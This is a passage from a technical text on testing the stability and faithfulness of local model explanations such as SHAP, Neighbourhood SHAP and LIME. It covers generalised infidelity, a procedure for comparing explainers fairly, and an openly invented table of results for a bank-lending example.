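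In one example, a model predicts bike rentals on a day with a normalised temperature of 0.82, well above the median of 0.50. SHAP gives temperature a positive attribution, but Neighbourhood SHAP gives it a negative one. In the data, rentals rise with temperature overall (a correlation of 0.47) but fall slightly among days about as hot as this one (a correlation of −0.08). Both signs can be correct, because the day is busier than a typical cool day but perhaps less busy than a slightly milder one. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore present Neighbourhood SHAP as a complement to SHAP.

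Neighbourhood SHAP's attributions approach zero as $\sigma$ does, so a test based on raw distances would give a narrow neighbourhood a better score, just as it does for shrinkage. The paper advises dividing the attributions by their standard deviation or the sum of their absolute values before comparing them. A tester can find out how much an explanation depends on distant data by removing one distant group from the reference cases and recomputing the explanation. If the attributions change, their readers need to know which population they refer to.

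### Testing each explanation on its neighbours

Ordinary infidelity tests an explanation on the input it was made for. Dhurandhar and colleagues also use generalised infidelity, which tests it on neighbouring inputs:

$$\mathrm{GI} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|\mathcal N_x|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal N_x}\big|f(x) - g_{x'}(x)\big|,$$

where $g_{x'}$ is the surrogate fitted for the neighbour $x'$. If the model gives an applicant a score of 0.60 and a neighbour's surrogate predicts 0.70, the pair contributes 0.10. This measures directly whether someone could reuse one applicant's explanation for a similar applicant.

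The two measures can differ greatly. On pictures of clothing, MeLIME's surrogates matched the model almost exactly at their own inputs but were 0.277 away from it at neighbouring ones. LINEX had more consistent coefficients on these pictures but a slightly worse generalised infidelity of 0.304. On CIFAR-10, LINEX again had more consistent coefficients, and its generalised infidelity was much lower (0.279 against 0.412). The CIFAR-10 result is much stronger evidence for LINEX, although coefficient inconsistency alone would favour it on both datasets.

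Generalised infidelity only partly closes the loophole in RL-LIM's reward. A surrogate with only an intercept is still nearly right whenever neighbours have similar predictions, so the tester should publish the result for that surrogate too. Generalised infidelity can also be unavoidably high for two inputs on opposite sides of a split in a decision tree.

If an explainer gives attributions without a surrogate, the tester can replace $e(x)$ with the neighbour's explanation $e(x')$ in the infidelity formula of Yeh and colleagues. The equivalent test for word lists is to remove the words on a neighbour's list from the text and measure how far the model's confidence falls.

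### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Fix the model, the test inputs, their neighbours, the reference values, the length of the lists and the scaling of the attributions. Include enough rare inputs to score them separately.
2. Give every method the same total number of queries, including those for training or for building a prior. A trained explainer that used 10 million queries in training breaks even with LIME at 5,000 queries each only after 2,000 explanations.
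3. Repeat everything with several seeds. For a trained explainer this means training it again, since retraining can change its rankings. Calculate error margins by resampling inputs rather than pairs, because pairs that share an input are not independent.
4. Add random attributions, the average explanation, the empty surrogate and a per-instance explainer with a very large number of samples.
5. Run an ablation that changes only the global component. With a prior, the tester can shuffle the global weights among the features. With a trained explainer, the tester can use the separate fits suggested for AIM, with the same masks and loss.
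6. Report stability, generalised infidelity and a deletion test, overall and by subgroup. If a selector and an approximator were trained together, add EVAL-X.
7. Plot stability against faithfulness, with a curve for each method that has an adjustable setting, such as the strength of a prior.

The high-sample explainer in step 4 shows how stable per-instance explanations are with almost no sampling noise. If a method that uses global information is much more stable than that, it must also be smoothing away differences that sampling noise didn't cause. The subgroup scores can help show whether those differences were real.

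The plot in step 7 should include a blend of the per-instance explanation and the average explanation, with the average's weight varied from 0% to 100%. This blend requires no new method, so a more elaborate explainer is worth its complexity only if it is more faithful than the blend at the same stability, or more stable at the same faithfulness.

### An invented set of results

Suppose a bank needs 10,000 explanations and can make 10 million queries, or 1,000 per explanation. Method P pulls each LIME fit towards a global prior. Method T is a trained explainer that uses all its queries in training. The test covers 500 applicants, including 50 rare cases, with ten features each. Each surrogate's intercept is set so that the surrogate matches the model at the input being explained. All the numbers below are invented except 0.20, which is the expected overlap between random lists of three out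 of ten features.

| Method (invented results) | Top-3 overlap (higher is better) | Generalised infidelity, all applicants (lower is better) | Generalised infidelity, rare applicants (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random attributions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Empty surrogate | none | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Average explanation | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| LIME, 1,000 queries each | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
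| LIME, 50,000 queries each | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Method P | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Method P, shuffled prior | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Method T | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Method T's masks and loss, separate fits | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

P is more stable than T and has the same overall infidelity, but for rare applicants its explanations predict the model's behaviour worse than the empty surrogate does. A paper that reported only the first two columns of results would miss this and probably recommend P. P is also more stable than LIME with 50,000 queries, so it removes more than sampling noise. The shuffled prior makes the explanations almost as stable as the real one does, so P's stability comes from the pull toward the prior, not from the prior's content. The content does improve infidelity for typical applicants.

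The results support T. It is nearly as stable as LIME with 50 times as many queries, and its infidelity is only slightly higher, even for rare applicants. Separate fits with the same masks and loss have an overlap of only 0.50, so most of T's gain over ordinary LIME comes from training across applicants. If the bank could run 500 million queries, high-sample LIME would do at least as well, and the bank wouldn't have to retrain an explainer each time it updated its model.
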